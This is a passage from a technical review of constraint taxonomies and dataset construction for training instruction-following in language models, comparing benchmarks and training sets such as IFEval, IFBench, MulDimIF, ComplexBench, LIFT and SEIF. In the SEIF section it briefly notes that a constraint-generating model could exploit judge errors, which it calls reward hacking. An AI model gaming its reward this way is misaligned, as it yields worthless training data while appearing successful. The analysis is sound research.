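| the same 25 types, family first | 6.7% | 23.3% |

Length's share ranges from 5% to 28%, although the taxonomy can express the same constraints in each case. Drawing the family first doesn't prevent this, because the seven length rules are still in the same pool as the other types in the code-checked family. Drawing one level at a time (family, then type, then rule) would keep length at 5.6% however many rules it had.

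These figures assume that constraints are drawn at random, whereas Guo and colleagues extract them from existing responses and have a language model select a set that suits each prompt. The frequency of "all uppercase" in their data therefore depends on how many of the original responses were in capitals and how often the selecting model chooses that constraint. Conflict rules also change the figures, because a generator that has already drawn "all uppercase" must reject "all lowercase".

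Splitting a constraint type can be a deliberate way to give it more weight. Pyatkin and colleagues wanted their model to get better at copying from the prompt, so they wrote several versions of the exercise, such as copying the request once, copying it N times, and copying a span of characters. Five of their 29 new training constraints involve copying, so these would make up 17% of an even draw, compared with 4% if copying were a single type among 25. A builder could get the same effect by keeping one copying type and giving it a larger weight. With explicit weights, splitting or merging types later for another reason, such as clearer test results, doesn't inadvertently change the training mixture.

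A brief search of papers published since June 2025 found no study that varies granularity alone. Without such a study, the case for any particular number of types rests on arithmetic and convenience. If the prompts and rewards stay the same, relabeling the constraints does not change the trained model, because the labels are not in the training input. Granularity affects training through how the builder uses the labels, chiefly in sampling and sometimes in the reward, as in *VERIF*. A useful experiment would fix the pool of templates, the range of values and the number of prompts, then draw constraints evenly from a coarse version of the list in one run and from a fine version in another. The test set's weights would need to come from neither list.

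### When a test constraint counts as new

The levels of a taxonomy also define degrees of novelty. Suppose a model has trained only on constraints of the form "use at most N sentences", with N between 20 and 40.

| What is new | Example of a test constraint | What the model has practised |
|---|---|---|
| value | use at most 12 sentences | the same wording and the same property |
| template | cap your answer at 30 sentences | the same property in other words |
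| type | use at most 200 words | limiting length by another unit |
| family | answer in JSON | obeying an added requirement of a different kind |
| way of checking | keep a formal tone | obeying requirements that a program can verify |

The last level isn't always above the others, because one family, such as format, can contain both code-checked and judged constraints. The order of the table also doesn't measure difficulty. A one-sentence limit is only a new value, but it may be harder to meet than a request to begin with a verb, which is a new type.

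Whether a constraint counts as unseen depends on the taxonomy. If the model above is tested on "use at most 200 words", the constraint is an unseen type under IFEval, which has separate types for words and sentences. RECAST puts both in one type, so the type is familiar and only the rule and template are new. FollowBench counts both length and JSON as format, so even the JSON request in the table belongs to a family the model has trained on. With the same training data and test, a result reported as success on unseen types in one taxonomy would be success on new wordings in another.

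This affects how to read IFBench, whose 58 constraints Pyatkin and colleagues describe as separate from the ones they train on. Some of them have close relatives in the training list:

| Training constraint | Test constraint | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| put a keyword in sentence n, as word m | put a keyword in sentence n, as word m | none in the published wording |
| include a palindrome | include at least 10 palindromes of 5 or more characters | number and length |
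| copy the text between two character positions | copy the text between two word positions | unit of counting |
| use one keyword once and another twice | use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times | number of keywords |
| start and end the response with the same word | start and end each paragraph with the same word | scope |

About ten of the 58 test constraints have a counterpart this close if the training list includes IFEval's constraints. The keyword-position constraint is new only in its value, but its family label changes from "keywords" in the training list to "words" in the test list. The family label for palindromes also changes. Anyone who compared only the labels would wrongly conclude that these tests involve new families.

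Most IFBench constraints are less similar to the training data than this. Nothing in the training list resembles alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. But the average over all 58 constraints combines near-duplicates with more novel ones, and the published breakdown is by group, so neither shows how much of the improvement came from the near-duplicates. Sorting test constraints by their similarity to the closest training constraint would be more informative than calling them all unseen.

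### New values for familiar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues tested new types and families as well, but their experiment on values isolates the smallest step. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, trained it with GRPO on the same constraints as the test, and measured accuracy on IFEval as training went on. Only the range of values in the training prompts differed between runs:

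- Same range: the values came from the range that the test uses.
- Wider range: the values came from a range that contains the test range and extends beyond it.
- Disjoint range: the values came from outside the test range. For "at most N sentences", N lay between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test.

The disjoint range did worst throughout training. The wider range did about as well as the same range and often better. The researchers plot these results as curves and don't state the size of the gaps in their text.

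The first result suggests that models don't fully learn a constraint as a general rule that applies to any value. If they did, a model that could keep to 30 sentences could also keep to 10. The overall score probably understates the effect, because several of IFEval's constraint types, such as the ban on commas and the all-capitals response, have no value to vary and so are the same in every run.

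The gap may have another explanation, at least for upper limits. A reply of a dozen sentences satisfies every limit from 20 to 40. A model that tends to write short replies would earn the full reward every time without counting, so GRPO would have no signal to learn from. The disjoint run may therefore have done worse because its training prompts were too easy rather than because the skill failed to carry over to smaller numbers. Training on limits of 1 to 20 and testing on 20 to 40 would help separate the two explanations.

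The second result is more useful to a builder. Widening the range put fewer training examples inside the test range, but accuracy didn't fall. It is also the easiest way to add variety, because it needs no new types, checkers or entries in the table of conflicts. Pyatkin and colleagues extend the ranges of IFEval's constraints in their main recipe. However, the experiment used only one starting model and one benchmark, and every test value lay inside the wider range, so it doesn't establish that varied values help with numbers outside the training range.

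## Where the categories come from and what they cover

The easiest way to get a list of constraint types is to copy a benchmark's, which comes with tested templates and working checkers. In 2024, NVIDIA attached constraints from IFEval's templates to synthetic prompts for its model Nemotron-4, and *Tulu 3* did much the same later that year. But a model trained this way practises exactly the types the benchmark tests, which can lead to the overfitting that Pyatkin and colleagues describe.

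A copied list can also be a bad fit for training. *Instructions are all you need* used GPT-4o to add constraints to 3,000 seed instructions, from a list of 23 code-checked and 25 judged types. The judged types are CFBench's 25, with much the same definitions and examples. CFBench uses a judge model for everything, so its list includes limits on words, sentences and paragraphs, and these became judged types in the training set. One published example is a maximum of 25 words, which a program could check exactly but the reward model that scores judged constraints can only estimate.

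The copied list also includes CFBench's contradictory type. A contradictory request can test how a model handles the conflict, but a training example that uses one can't include a response that satisfies it.

GPT-4o could also depart from the list, which its prompt calls "just suggestions". For a seed task about naming the emotion in a sentence, the added constraints were:

- the word "exuberant" in at least one category description
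- a scenario in which a character has mixed emotions
- a maximum of 25 words
- the style of a psychological evaluation report
- an audience of high school psychology students.

All five fit CFBench types, but it's hard to know how closely the rest of the data follows the list. Judged constraints make up 62% of the constraints in the five-constraint prompts, and the published counts aren't broken down by type. Finding out what the dataset contains would require labeling the finished constraints.

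Experts can also write a list themselves. ComplexBench (Wen, 2024) has 4 families and 19 types, and the researchers collected its data by hand. (Zhang and colleagues call the four families "types.") Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 training constraints of their own. Experts can make the types distinct and aim them at particular skills, but they have to guess which ones users care about.

### Mining real requests

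Builders can reduce the guesswork by starting from what people have asked for. For CFBench, Zhang and colleagues gathered several million instructions from online logs and standard language tasks, then used length filters and clustering to cut them to 30,000. Language models extracted individual constraints, generated variations on them and kept more than 5,000 meaningful ones. Domain experts removed unreasonable constraints and sorted the rest into the 10 families and 25 types.

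This process is good at finding kinds of request that an expert might not think of, such as contradictory ones, but it doesn't preserve how often people make them. Even a very common constraint appears only once in a list of distinct constraints, and variations written by models are mixed in with the users' own. Zhang and colleagues also balanced the types in the finished test. Content constraints still make up about a third of the total (1,385 of 4,108), but that isn't an estimate of their share in the logs.

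*UltraIF* (2025) splits each real prompt into a simpler request, a set of constraints and a yes/no question for each constraint, then trains a model on the results to add similar constraints to other requests. A judge model later answers the questions for each response and explains its verdicts. The method has no fixed list of types, so the constraints can be as varied as the original prompts. However, nobody decides how common each type should be, and gaps are hard to notice unless someone classifies the output afterwards.

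### Reading constraints off existing responses

Another approach, called back-translation, starts from a response and works out which constraints it already satisfies. Suppose a stored answer about composting is 180 words long, addresses the reader as "you" and ends with a question. The builder could add a 200-word limit and requests for the second person and a closing question to the original prompt. Crab, a 2024 dataset, uses this approach, with a Llama 3 model writing the constraints.

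Peng and colleagues adopted the method for VerInstruct. They sampled 25,000 prompts and responses from four public datasets and had Llama 3.1 70B describe constraints that each response implicitly met, such as its language style. Language models often misjudge length, so a script computed the length constraints from the responses. A second model wrote programs to check the length, format and keyword constraints. Removing prompts with fewer than two constraints left about 22,000 prompts, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

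The main advantage is that the constraints should be compatible, because one response already satisfies them all. A builder can therefore write long lists of constraints without needing a table of conflicts, as long as the model describes the response correctly. Peng and colleagues also say that the method produces few unrealistic cases.

Constraints extracted from stored responses can only describe what those responses look like. Few responses are entirely in lowercase or avoid a common letter, so those types will be rare unless the builder adds them separately. Prohibitions are also hard to extract, because every response leaves out almost everything and the extracting model has to guess which omission a user might have requested. Many of the constraints may also be too easy. If most answers to a question are polite and have three paragraphs, a model trained on the data may satisfy requests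 for both without learning anything about constraints. RECAST, which also extracts constraints from responses, has the same limitation.

### Having a model invent constraints

AutoIF, a 2024 method, uses a language model to expand a small set of handwritten constraints and to write a checking program and test cases for each new one. Running the programs on the test cases exposes many of the faulty programs. A dataset builder can then add constraint types without writing every checker by hand.

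*Rufus-Air* uses a similar approach. Its developers wrote a pool of single constraints, and a teacher model, Qwen3-235B, expanded them into sets of two to six and wrote a Python checker for each constraint. One example asks for exactly three paragraphs of under 40 words each, with the word "therefore" used exactly once. The developers attached these sets to existing user queries and filtered the results in two ways:

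- They removed a prompt as too easy if the model they were training passed it in more than 80% of eight attempts.
- They removed a prompt as too hard or faulty if the teacher failed it four times in a row.

This left about 14,000 prompts. The second filter removes impossible combinations and broken checkers with little effort, but it also removes constraints that are possible but too difficult for the teacher. The finished dataset may therefore lack some constraint types from the original pool, and a list of the pool's contents wouldn't show this.

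The instruction-following stage of training raised IFBench accuracy from 63.8% to 77.8% and IFEval accuracy from 90.5% to 94.5%. That stage also used 13,000 multi-turn conversations in which a model played a user trying to make the assistant fail, so the gains don't come from the invented constraints alone.

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, train the generator as well. One model, the Instructor, adds constraints to a seed instruction, and another, the Follower, tries to satisfy them. Both start as copies of the same base model. Frozen copies of the latest Follower act as a filter, which rejects invalid or conflicting instructions, and as a judge, which estimates the share of constraints that a response satisfies. If A is that share, the rewards are:

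- Instructor: 1 − A if the filter accepts the instruction, and 0 if it doesn't.
- Follower: A.

If the Follower satisfies two of five constraints, the Instructor scores 0.6 and the Follower would score 0.4. Ren and colleagues train the Instructor with the Follower frozen, then train the Follower on the new instructions, and repeat the cycle three times. The constraints should get harder as the Follower improves.

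The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on IFEval from 73.9% to 78.6% and its score on CFBench from 47% to 51%. When the Instructor didn't evolve, the scores were 75.9% and 48%.

The Instructor still works from a list of 49 suggested types, which are CFBench's 25 and all of IFEval's 25 except the choice from given options. The gains on those two benchmarks are therefore mostly on types that were in the training list. *SEIF* also inherits the contradictory type, which its filter is supposed to reject.

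The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone would want the constraint, so the mix of types may drift towards the Follower's weaknesses and away from common requests. It may also drift towards the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks a constraint as broken, the Instructor gets the same reward as for a constraint that was actually hard. This leaves room for reward hacking, in which the Instructor is rewarded without producing useful training material.

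### What people ask for

*WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on real requests. Its requests come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare language models. The first version of the dataset has 11,813 requests, with 29,874 distinct constraints and an average of 3.25 per request. A later version has 7,523 requests.

To build the first version, Lior and colleagues took the first message of each conversation in a public log and removed messages that were toxic, not in English or about code. They used a Llama model to classify whether each remaining message was a task with constraints and kept the 10% with the highest confidence scores. Another Llama model split these messages into individual constraints. Annotators rated 100 of the splits for correctness, completeness and independence, and the average scores were between 4.6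 and 4.8 out of 5.

The researchers developed their taxonomy from earlier ones and from the words that appeared most often in the constraints. A language model then assigned each constraint to one of eight classes:

- Include/avoid: something the response must contain or leave out.
- Focus/emphasis: a topic or aspect that should get more attention.
- Style and tone: formality, register or emotion.
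- Format and structure: layout and organisation.
- Length: limits on words, characters or sentences, and general requests for brevity.
- Persona and role: a character or expert for the model to imitate.
- Ensure quality: accuracy, coherence, lack of bias and similar qualities.
- Editing: how to change, or preserve, a text that the user supplies.

Include/avoid and focus/emphasis are the most common classes. The exact shares appear only in a chart.

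The filter may have affected this result. Its prompt gives examples of phrases that indicate a constraint, including "avoid mentioning" and "make sure to follow this". Keeping only the most confident 10% probably favours requests with explicit wording like this over requests that only imply their constraints, for example by describing a small flat and a tight budget. Chatbot Arena users are also an unusual group, and Lior and colleagues found that some requests with many constraints were attempts to trick models into saying forbidden things.

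Even so, the contrast with IFEval is large. IFEval can check whether a word is present or absent, but it has no check for emphasis, one of the two most common classes, or for persona, quality or the editing of a supplied text. Single requests also combine kinds of constraint that benchmarks tend to separate. One user wanted a 16-line poem about a nervous puppy that mentioned its black spots and included at least two lines of dialogue from its new family. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, likewise criticizes earlier tests for mostly using either format constraints or semantic ones.

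### Calculating coverage

Coverage puts a number on this kind of gap. It is the share of constraints in a sample of real requests whose types occur in the training data. If f(k) is the share of the sample that belongs to type k, then

coverage = the sum of f(k) over every type k in the training data.

Lior and colleagues publish some of their requests in full and label each constraint with a class. Seven of these requests, with 20 constraints in total, are enough for a worked example, although the researchers chose them for variety and they don't represent the whole dataset. Suppose a model has trained on all 25 of IFEval's types and no others.

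| Class | Examples from the seven requests | Constraints | With a matching IFEval type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include/avoid | mention the puppy's black spots; name five bodybuilding divisions | 6 | 2 |
| Length | 16 lines; at most 150 words | 4 | 1 |
| Editing | change 75% of the words; do not paraphrase | 3 | 0 |
| Format and structure | give each restaurant's name and description in a set layout | 2 | 0 |
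| Focus/emphasis | consider that inexperience may come from a lack of courage | 2 | 0 |
| Persona and role | act as a yoga coach | 2 | 0 |
| Style and tone | be professional and encouraging | 1 | 0 |
| Ensure quality | (none) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 3 |

The three matches are the 150-word limit and two lists of names that a keyword checker could find. Coverage is 3/20, or 15%, and would be 20% if a request to address four named points counted as IFEval's "multiple sections" type.

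Suppose the builder measures coverage with the eight classes instead. IFEval has types in three of them (include/avoid, length, and format and structure), so all 12 constraints in those classes count as covered, and coverage rises to 60%. If the builder merges include/avoid and focus/emphasis into a single "content" class, coverage rises to 70%. With only one class, it would be 100%.

Merging constraint types doesn't change the training data, but it can raise the coverage total and never lowers it. If one type is in the training data and the other isn't, merging them adds the missing type's whole frequency to the total. Someone who trained a model to include keywords could therefore claim to have covered "content", even though the model was never trained to give one argument more emphasis than another.

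A very fine list has the opposite problem. If "at most 150 words" and "at most 200 words" were separate types, a dataset could have low coverage even if it taught the model to obey both. No level of detail is correct for every purpose, so a coverage figure should come with the list behind it, and comparing two datasets requires the same list and the same sample. Coverage also doesn't reflect quantity, so one training example of a type counts as much as 10,000.

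Users care about the whole request. None of the seven requests consists entirely of constraints that match IFEval types, and only three consist entirely of constraints from the three covered classes. If coverage were 80% and the constraints in a request were independent, about half of requests with three constraints would contain at least one uncovered type. But real constraints aren't independent. Lior and colleagues found that persona constraints often occur with style constraints and rarely with length or format constraints, so the true proportion could be higher or lower.

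### Checkable constraints and common ones

IFEval's reliance on programs only partly explains its low coverage. Of the 17 unmatched constraints in the example, a program could check at least four: the 16 lines, the restaurant layout, the 75% of words changed and the ban on paraphrasing. The last two require comparing the response with the user's text. Adding these four types would raise coverage from 15% to 35% without a judge model. Most of the other 13, such as acting as a yoga coach, would need one.

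There is also a case for training on less common constraints. If a type made up 5% of constraints and models failed it 60% of the time, it would cause as many failures as one that made up 30% and that models failed 10% of the time. A builder who wants to reduce failures should therefore consider both how common a constraint is and how often models fail it. All 14 models that Lior and colleagues tested did worse on length than on other classes, and lists of easily checked constraints at least include length. How much worse the models did is uncertain, because a judge model scored the responses and judge models are bad at counting. In a small check, human annotators agreed with the judge in 15 of 20 cases.

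Lior and colleagues also found that models ranked similarly on their benchmark and on IFEval, with a Kendall's tau of 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, was even higher at 0.96, so the rankings seem to reflect general ability. The similarity between the benchmark and IFEval rankings doesn't show that IFEval's narrow list is a good enough substitute for real requests, or that training on its constraint types would improve a model's handling of others.

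### Constraints in other languages

*WILDIFEVAL* excludes non-English requests, so a dataset could have high coverage on it and still omit constraints that matter in other languages. In Korean, for example, verb endings show how formal the writer is being towards the reader, and writers use other honorific forms to show respect for the people they mention. A request for a particular level of politeness therefore affects nearly every sentence.

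IFEval has no type for this. In a taxonomy written for English, it would probably count as tone and be left to a judge model, although a program could recognise many of the endings. Three of IFEval's 25 types concern capital or lowercase letters, a distinction the Korean alphabet doesn't have. A Korean translation of the list would include types that don't apply and lack one that users need.

The Korean telecoms company KT describes a wider version of this problem in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). KT says existing models often train on too little Korean text or on poor-quality text, and that their replies can sound unnatural or be in another language. For its own models, KT classifies the documents used in the first stage of training by language, domain and source, and by whether they are written or spoken and formal or informal. It tracks the share of each group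 and generates more text for underrepresented domains.

These labels describe documents, and "formal or informal" is much coarser than the choices a Korean writer makes. But the same procedure would work for constraints. A builder could collect Korean requests, label the politeness level each one specifies, and compare the frequencies with those in the training data.

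## Sorting by number, combination, position and wording

A list of families and types describes each constraint separately, but two prompts with the same types of constraint can still require very different responses. Suppose a shop needs a help page about refunds. One prompt requires at most 150 words, a bulleted list and the word "receipt". Another requires a summary of the policy in at most 150 words, then a bulleted list of the exceptions and, if the customer paid by gift card, a final sentence containing "receipt". Both prompts have one length, one format and one keyword constraint, but the second also has an order of steps, a condition and requirements that apply to different parts of the response.

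A generator that only samples from a list of types doesn't control these differences. It will usually produce prompts like the flower-shop example, with several unrelated constraints that all apply to the whole response. Some builders therefore also label how many constraints a prompt has, how they depend on one another, which part of the response each one governs, and how they are worded.

### Wording and number in MulDimIF

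Ye and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks vary the categories of constraint but little else. In MulDimIF, they give each prompt a pattern and a difficulty level as well as its families. The three patterns, which they based on a public guide to writing prompts, are:

- Listing: the constraints follow the task as a numbered list. One prompt asks which 10 countries have the most golf courses for their population, then requires at most 50 words and at least 3 sentences.
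- Incorporation: the constraints are part of the running text. A question about reverse-engineering a video game goes on to require a JSON object with at least three levels of nesting and the keyword "decompilation".
- Example: three sample questions and answers with similar constraints come before the request.

In the published prompts that use the example pattern, the final question still states its own constraints. The model can copy from the samples but doesn't have to infer the rule from them, whereas in FollowBench's example family it must.

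The four levels depend on how many families a prompt draws on, with one or two constraints from each. Ye and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Level | Families | Constraints | Training prompts | Test prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1–2 | 610 | 300 | 80.82% |
| II | 2 | 2–4 | 1,614 | 300 | 62.7% |
| III | 3 | 3–6 | 2,522 | 300 | 49.7% |
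| IV | 4 | 4–8 | 3,160 | 300 | 36.76% |
| Total | | | 7,906 | 1,200 | |

The number of families and the number of constraints rise together from level to level, so comparing levels can't show which of them makes a prompt harder. The dataset could help separate the two, because a prompt with exactly four constraints may belong to Level II, III or IV. Comparing only those prompts would vary the number of families but not the number of constraints. However, the published scores group prompts only by level.

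Much of the fall may come from having more chances to fail. If a model satisfies all the constraints from one family 80.8% of the time, and failures in different families are independent, it should succeed on about 65% of prompts with two families, 53% with three and 43% with four. The actual averages were 63%, 50% and 37%. Other causes, such as constraints interfering with one another, may explain the smaller, remaining part of the fall.

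Accuracy also varied with wording. Averaged over the 18 models, it was 63% with the example pattern, 57% with listing and 52% with incorporation. Each prompt has only one pattern, though, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

Having a model reword prompts can also introduce errors. One MulDimIF prompt about the journalist Ida B. Wells requires every word of the answer to start with a capital letter, and every word of the request does too. The model that wrote the prompt apparently obeyed the constraint as well as stating it, which gave the answering model an example. Goldstein and colleagues had the same problem when they used a model to reword prompts for LIFT. Some requests came back in capitals, or in German with emoji, and they left the rewording step out of the released data.

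Ye and colleagues then used GRPO to train six models of up to 14 billion parameters, with the number of satisfied constraints as the reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved most:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Example pattern | 40.3% | 89.0% |
| Listing pattern | 36.0% | 91.0% |
| Incorporation pattern | 32.3% | 84.3% |
| Level I | 64.7% | 94.3% |
| Level IV | 12.0% | 84.0% |
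| Whole MulDimIF test | 36.2% | 88.1% |
| IFEval (prompt level, strict) | 70.8% | 79.1% |

After training, all six models scored between 82% and 88% on the MulDimIF test, up from between 33% and 64%. But the same program generated the training and test prompts, so the test mostly contains familiar types of constraint attached to new tasks. Gains on other tests were smaller. Llama gained 8 points on IFEval, while Qwen3-14B without its reasoning mode gained less than 1 point from 86%. On Multi-IF, which tests multi-turn conversations in eight languages, Llama rose from 68.6% to 78.4%, although all the training prompts had a single turn.

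These results show that the dataset is effective, but not how much the patterns and levels contributed. Measuring their contribution would require a comparison with data from the same four families in which every prompt used one pattern or stayed at Level I.

### Constraints that depend on one another

MulDimIF's levels count constraints but don't describe how they relate. FollowBench's levels count them too, and *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* lists IFEval as using only one kind of combination, in which every constraint applies at once. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced ComplexBench to test other combinations as well:

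| Combination | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| And | satisfy several constraints at once | summarise a news story in bullet points and within 100 words |
| Chain | complete several tasks in order | introduce the *Mona Lisa* by giving its year, then its background, then its impact |
| Selection | check a condition and follow the matching branch | describe a painting in English if it contains an animal, and otherwise in Chinese |
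| Nested | handle one combination inside another | decide whether a customer's comment is negative and, if so, respond according to whether the complaint is about the product |

Wen and colleagues checked whether people write such prompts by examining 300 everyday and 300 professional requests from a chat service with more than a million daily users. The everyday requests were relatively simple, but the professional ones included selection and nested combinations. A dataset builder could therefore match every constraint type in a sample of business requests and still have no training examples that contain a condition.

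Combinations also affect scoring. The *Mona Lisa* contains no animal, so a model given the selection prompt should describe it in Chinese. Suppose the prompt also asks for a single paragraph in that branch, and the model writes a single paragraph in English. Averaging the two checks would give it 50%, even though it followed the wrong branch. ComplexBench gives it zero, because a check counts as passed only if the checks it depends on also pass:

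r′(q) = r(q) × r(p₁) × … × r(pₖ)

Here r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, q is the check being scored, and p₁ to pₖ are the checks it depends on. In a chain, the checks on each later task depend on those for the task before it. When Wen and colleagues compared 500 pairs of responses, scores calculated this way matched human preferences in 61.4% of pairs, against 57.4% without the dependencies. Dependencies also matter in training, because a reward based on the share of constraints satisfied would give half credit to a response that carried out the wrong branch well.

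In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 scored 88% on "and" prompts, 77% on chains, 77% on selections and 68% on prompts with both chains and selections. The number of constraints doesn't explain the lower selection score, because selection prompts averaged between 2.1 and 3.8 constraints, depending on the depth of nesting, while "and" prompts averaged 4.1. The scoring rule explains some of the gap, since one early mistake can cancel several later successes. The selection prompts were also much longer.

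Selection creates another difficulty in generating training data, because a model can guess the branch. The people writing ComplexBench's two-branch prompts had made the first branch correct about 70% of the time, so the researchers changed the conditions to make each branch equally likely to be correct. Without a similar correction, a model in training could earn most of the reward by always choosing the first branch.

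A stricter test keeps the branches but changes the condition, for example by replacing the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a horse, and counts a group as correct only if the model gets every version right. On nested selections, GPT-4 got 14.9% of the groups right.

Wen and colleagues brought combinations of constraints into training data with *IF-CRITIC*. They had DeepSeek-R1 add constraints to simpler requests, using their list of constraint types and four ways of combining them, and got 18,500 training instructions. Their training experiments compare judges and reward models, so they don't show whether including chains and selections made the data more useful.

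### Constraints on one part of a response

A constraint's scope is the part of the response it applies to. Most benchmarks described so far check every constraint against the whole response. In LIFT, Goldstein and colleagues attach most constraints to a section of an outline, so a prompt can require one section to be in French and leave the others in English.

The training set, LIFT-Train, has 34,258 examples, and the accompanying test set, LIFT-Bench, has 784. Each dataset is divided into ten subsets. Eight have outlines and section-level constraints, while the other two have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole response.

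A builder can use scope to vary the number of constraints in a prompt separately from their density, meaning the number on any one section. Goldstein and colleagues estimated how a section's score changed when they added constraints elsewhere in the document but kept the number on that section fixed. For each step up in the total load, the score fell by about 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. A long list of constraints therefore does little harm to the strongest models' scores if it is spread over a long document.

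Whole-response constraints were harder than section-level ones for most models. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the subsets with section-level constraints and 0.71 on those without, even though the latter have at most ten constraints. On prompts with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models compared still did significantly worse on whole-response constraints. This may be because a requirement such as writing in capitals is easier to break over a whole document than in one section.

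Section-level constraints are also easier to judge. The judge model in LIFT had an F1 score of 0.54 against human labels when it was given the full prompt and response, and it accepted 292 of 305 cases. Its F1 score rose to 0.73 when it was given only the relevant passage and a short description of the section's purpose.

To test whether skill with one scope carries over to the other, Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on section-level constraints alone, on whole-response constraints alone, and on a mixture:

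| Constraints in the test | Before training | After training only on the other scope | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole response | 0.604 | 0.805 | 0.896 |
| one section | 0.691 | 0.798 | 0.919 |

Training on section-level constraints produced about 69% of the mixture's improvement on whole-response prompts, while training on whole-response constraints produced about 47% of its improvement on section-level prompts. The mixture was the same size as the single-scope sets, so its advantage doesn't come from having more data. Both scopes are therefore worth including, although a builder who can use only one still gets a good deal of transfer, with somewhat more from section-level constraints.

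LIFT's section-level and whole-response prompts also differ in wording. LIFT lists section-level constraints as bullet points but puts whole-response constraints into running prose, much like the listing and incorporation patterns in MulDimIF. Some of the loss in transfer may come from this difference in wording rather than from scope. The LIFT code can also write whole-response constraints as a bulleted list, but the released data doesn't use this option. Training on prompts written that way would help to separate the two effects.

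Both kinds of prompt also use largely the same constraint types, so the result is evidence that a model can apply a familiar requirement to a different part of a response. It has little bearing on requirements the model was not trained on.

### How many constraints to put in a prompt

Builders also have to choose how many constraints to combine in each training prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on prompts with multiple constraints, varying the maximum from one to six. Training with up to five or six constraints gave better results than stopping at three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. The best result on IFBench also came from training on more than one constraint per prompt.

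One explanation is that combining constraints teaches a model to plan for several requirements at once. A simpler one is that the model gets more practice at following constraints in general. If the number of prompts stays the same, a dataset with one to six constraints per prompt, evenly distributed, contains 3.5 times as many constraints as a dataset with one per prompt.

Combining constraints also leaves GRPO with fewer groups in which every response earns the same reward. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt. Suppose a model satisfies each constraint 95% of the time, independently. With one constraint, all 16 responses will pass in 44% of groups, and the model will learn nothing from those groups. With five constraints, all 16 will satisfy every constraint in only about 2% of groups. Comparing 60,000 single-constraint prompts with 12,000 five-constraint prompts would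 keep the total number of constraints equal but would not remove this difference in the learning signal.

Using many constraints is harder when training requires stored responses. Of the five models that Pyatkin and colleagues used for their DPO data, the best, Qwen-72B, satisfied every constraint in 26% of prompts, and the weakest did so in 6%. Each prompt had up to five constraints. Of the prompts that models answered perfectly, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five. A builder who keeps only perfect responses will therefore lose most of the difficult prompts unless much stronger models write the responses.

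Guo and colleagues built RECAST partly because, to their knowledge, existing datasets had no more than ten constraints per example. They started from a public dataset released with Tülu 3, extracted extra constraints from its responses and added many of them to each prompt. Several models then wrote new responses, and a vote among models selected the best. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B trained on the original dataset with the same model trained on RECAST gives some idea of the effect of the extra constraints. The scores are the percentage of test prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint, and higher levels have more constraints.

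| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original dataset, supervised | 19.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| RECAST, supervised | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| RECAST, supervised, then reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

RECAST didn't help at the lowest level, but it did at the other three. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern after supervised training. This suggests that training on heavily constrained prompts helps most with prompts of the same kind, though the new responses may also have contributed. The differences at Level 4 are small. If each level has 200 prompts, as the half-point steps in the scores suggest, the 2.5-point gap between the two supervised models is five prompts.

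The order of the training prompts seems to matter less. Goldstein and colleagues found that moving from lightly to heavily constrained prompts gave about the same results as mixing them throughout. But neighbouring difficulty levels in their data overlap, so the two orderings may not have differed much.

### Keeping contradictory constraints apart

Every constraint added to a prompt can conflict with those already there. Pyatkin and colleagues use their table of conflicts to rule out incompatible pairs, but checking pairs isn't always enough. Consider these three requirements:

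- write exactly three paragraphs
- put at least two sentences in each paragraph
- use at most five sentences in total.

If a prompt asks for three paragraphs, two sentences per paragraph and fewer than six sentences in total, a response can satisfy any two of these constraints but not all three, because three paragraphs of two sentences make six. The conflict also depends on the values, since a limit of six sentences would be compatible with the other two.

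A language model can check the whole set of constraints instead. Each time Ye and colleagues add constraints to a MulDimIF prompt, a model checks that the new ones are present and that none conflict, and their code discards prompts that fail. Six annotators then spent four weeks reviewing all 9,106 prompts and their checking programs. For *IF-CRITIC*, Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 check that its generated instructions were unambiguous and logically consistent. RECAST avoids most conflicts by taking its constraints from existing responses.

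Whether two constraints conflict depends on their scope and how they are combined. "All uppercase" and "all lowercase" are incompatible if both apply to the whole response, but not if they apply to different sections. A prompt can't require a response to be entirely in English and entirely in Chinese, but it can require one or the other depending on a condition. Filtering prompts with a table that lists only incompatible pairs of types would exclude these valid prompts, so a builder who varies scope or uses selection has to check for conflicts within each section or branch.

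LIFT does not check the full set of constraints. Goldstein and colleagues design each type's generator to avoid obvious problems, for example by giving a section no more than one output language. This makes it easy to add new types, but it can also allow awkward combinations. In the ice hockey prompt described earlier, the section that must use the word "tournament" at least three times must also be in German, where the usual word is "Turnier".

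## Whether more constraint types help with new ones

Users will always ask for things that a dataset builder didn't think to list, so a longer list of constraint types is most valuable if training on it also helps a model follow constraints that aren't on it. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that it does, and that both the number and the variety of training constraints matter. Their main result supports the first conclusion, since a model trained on 54 types of code-checked constraint got much better at a test of 58 others. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from having 54 types rather than, say, 20.

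### The two constraint lists

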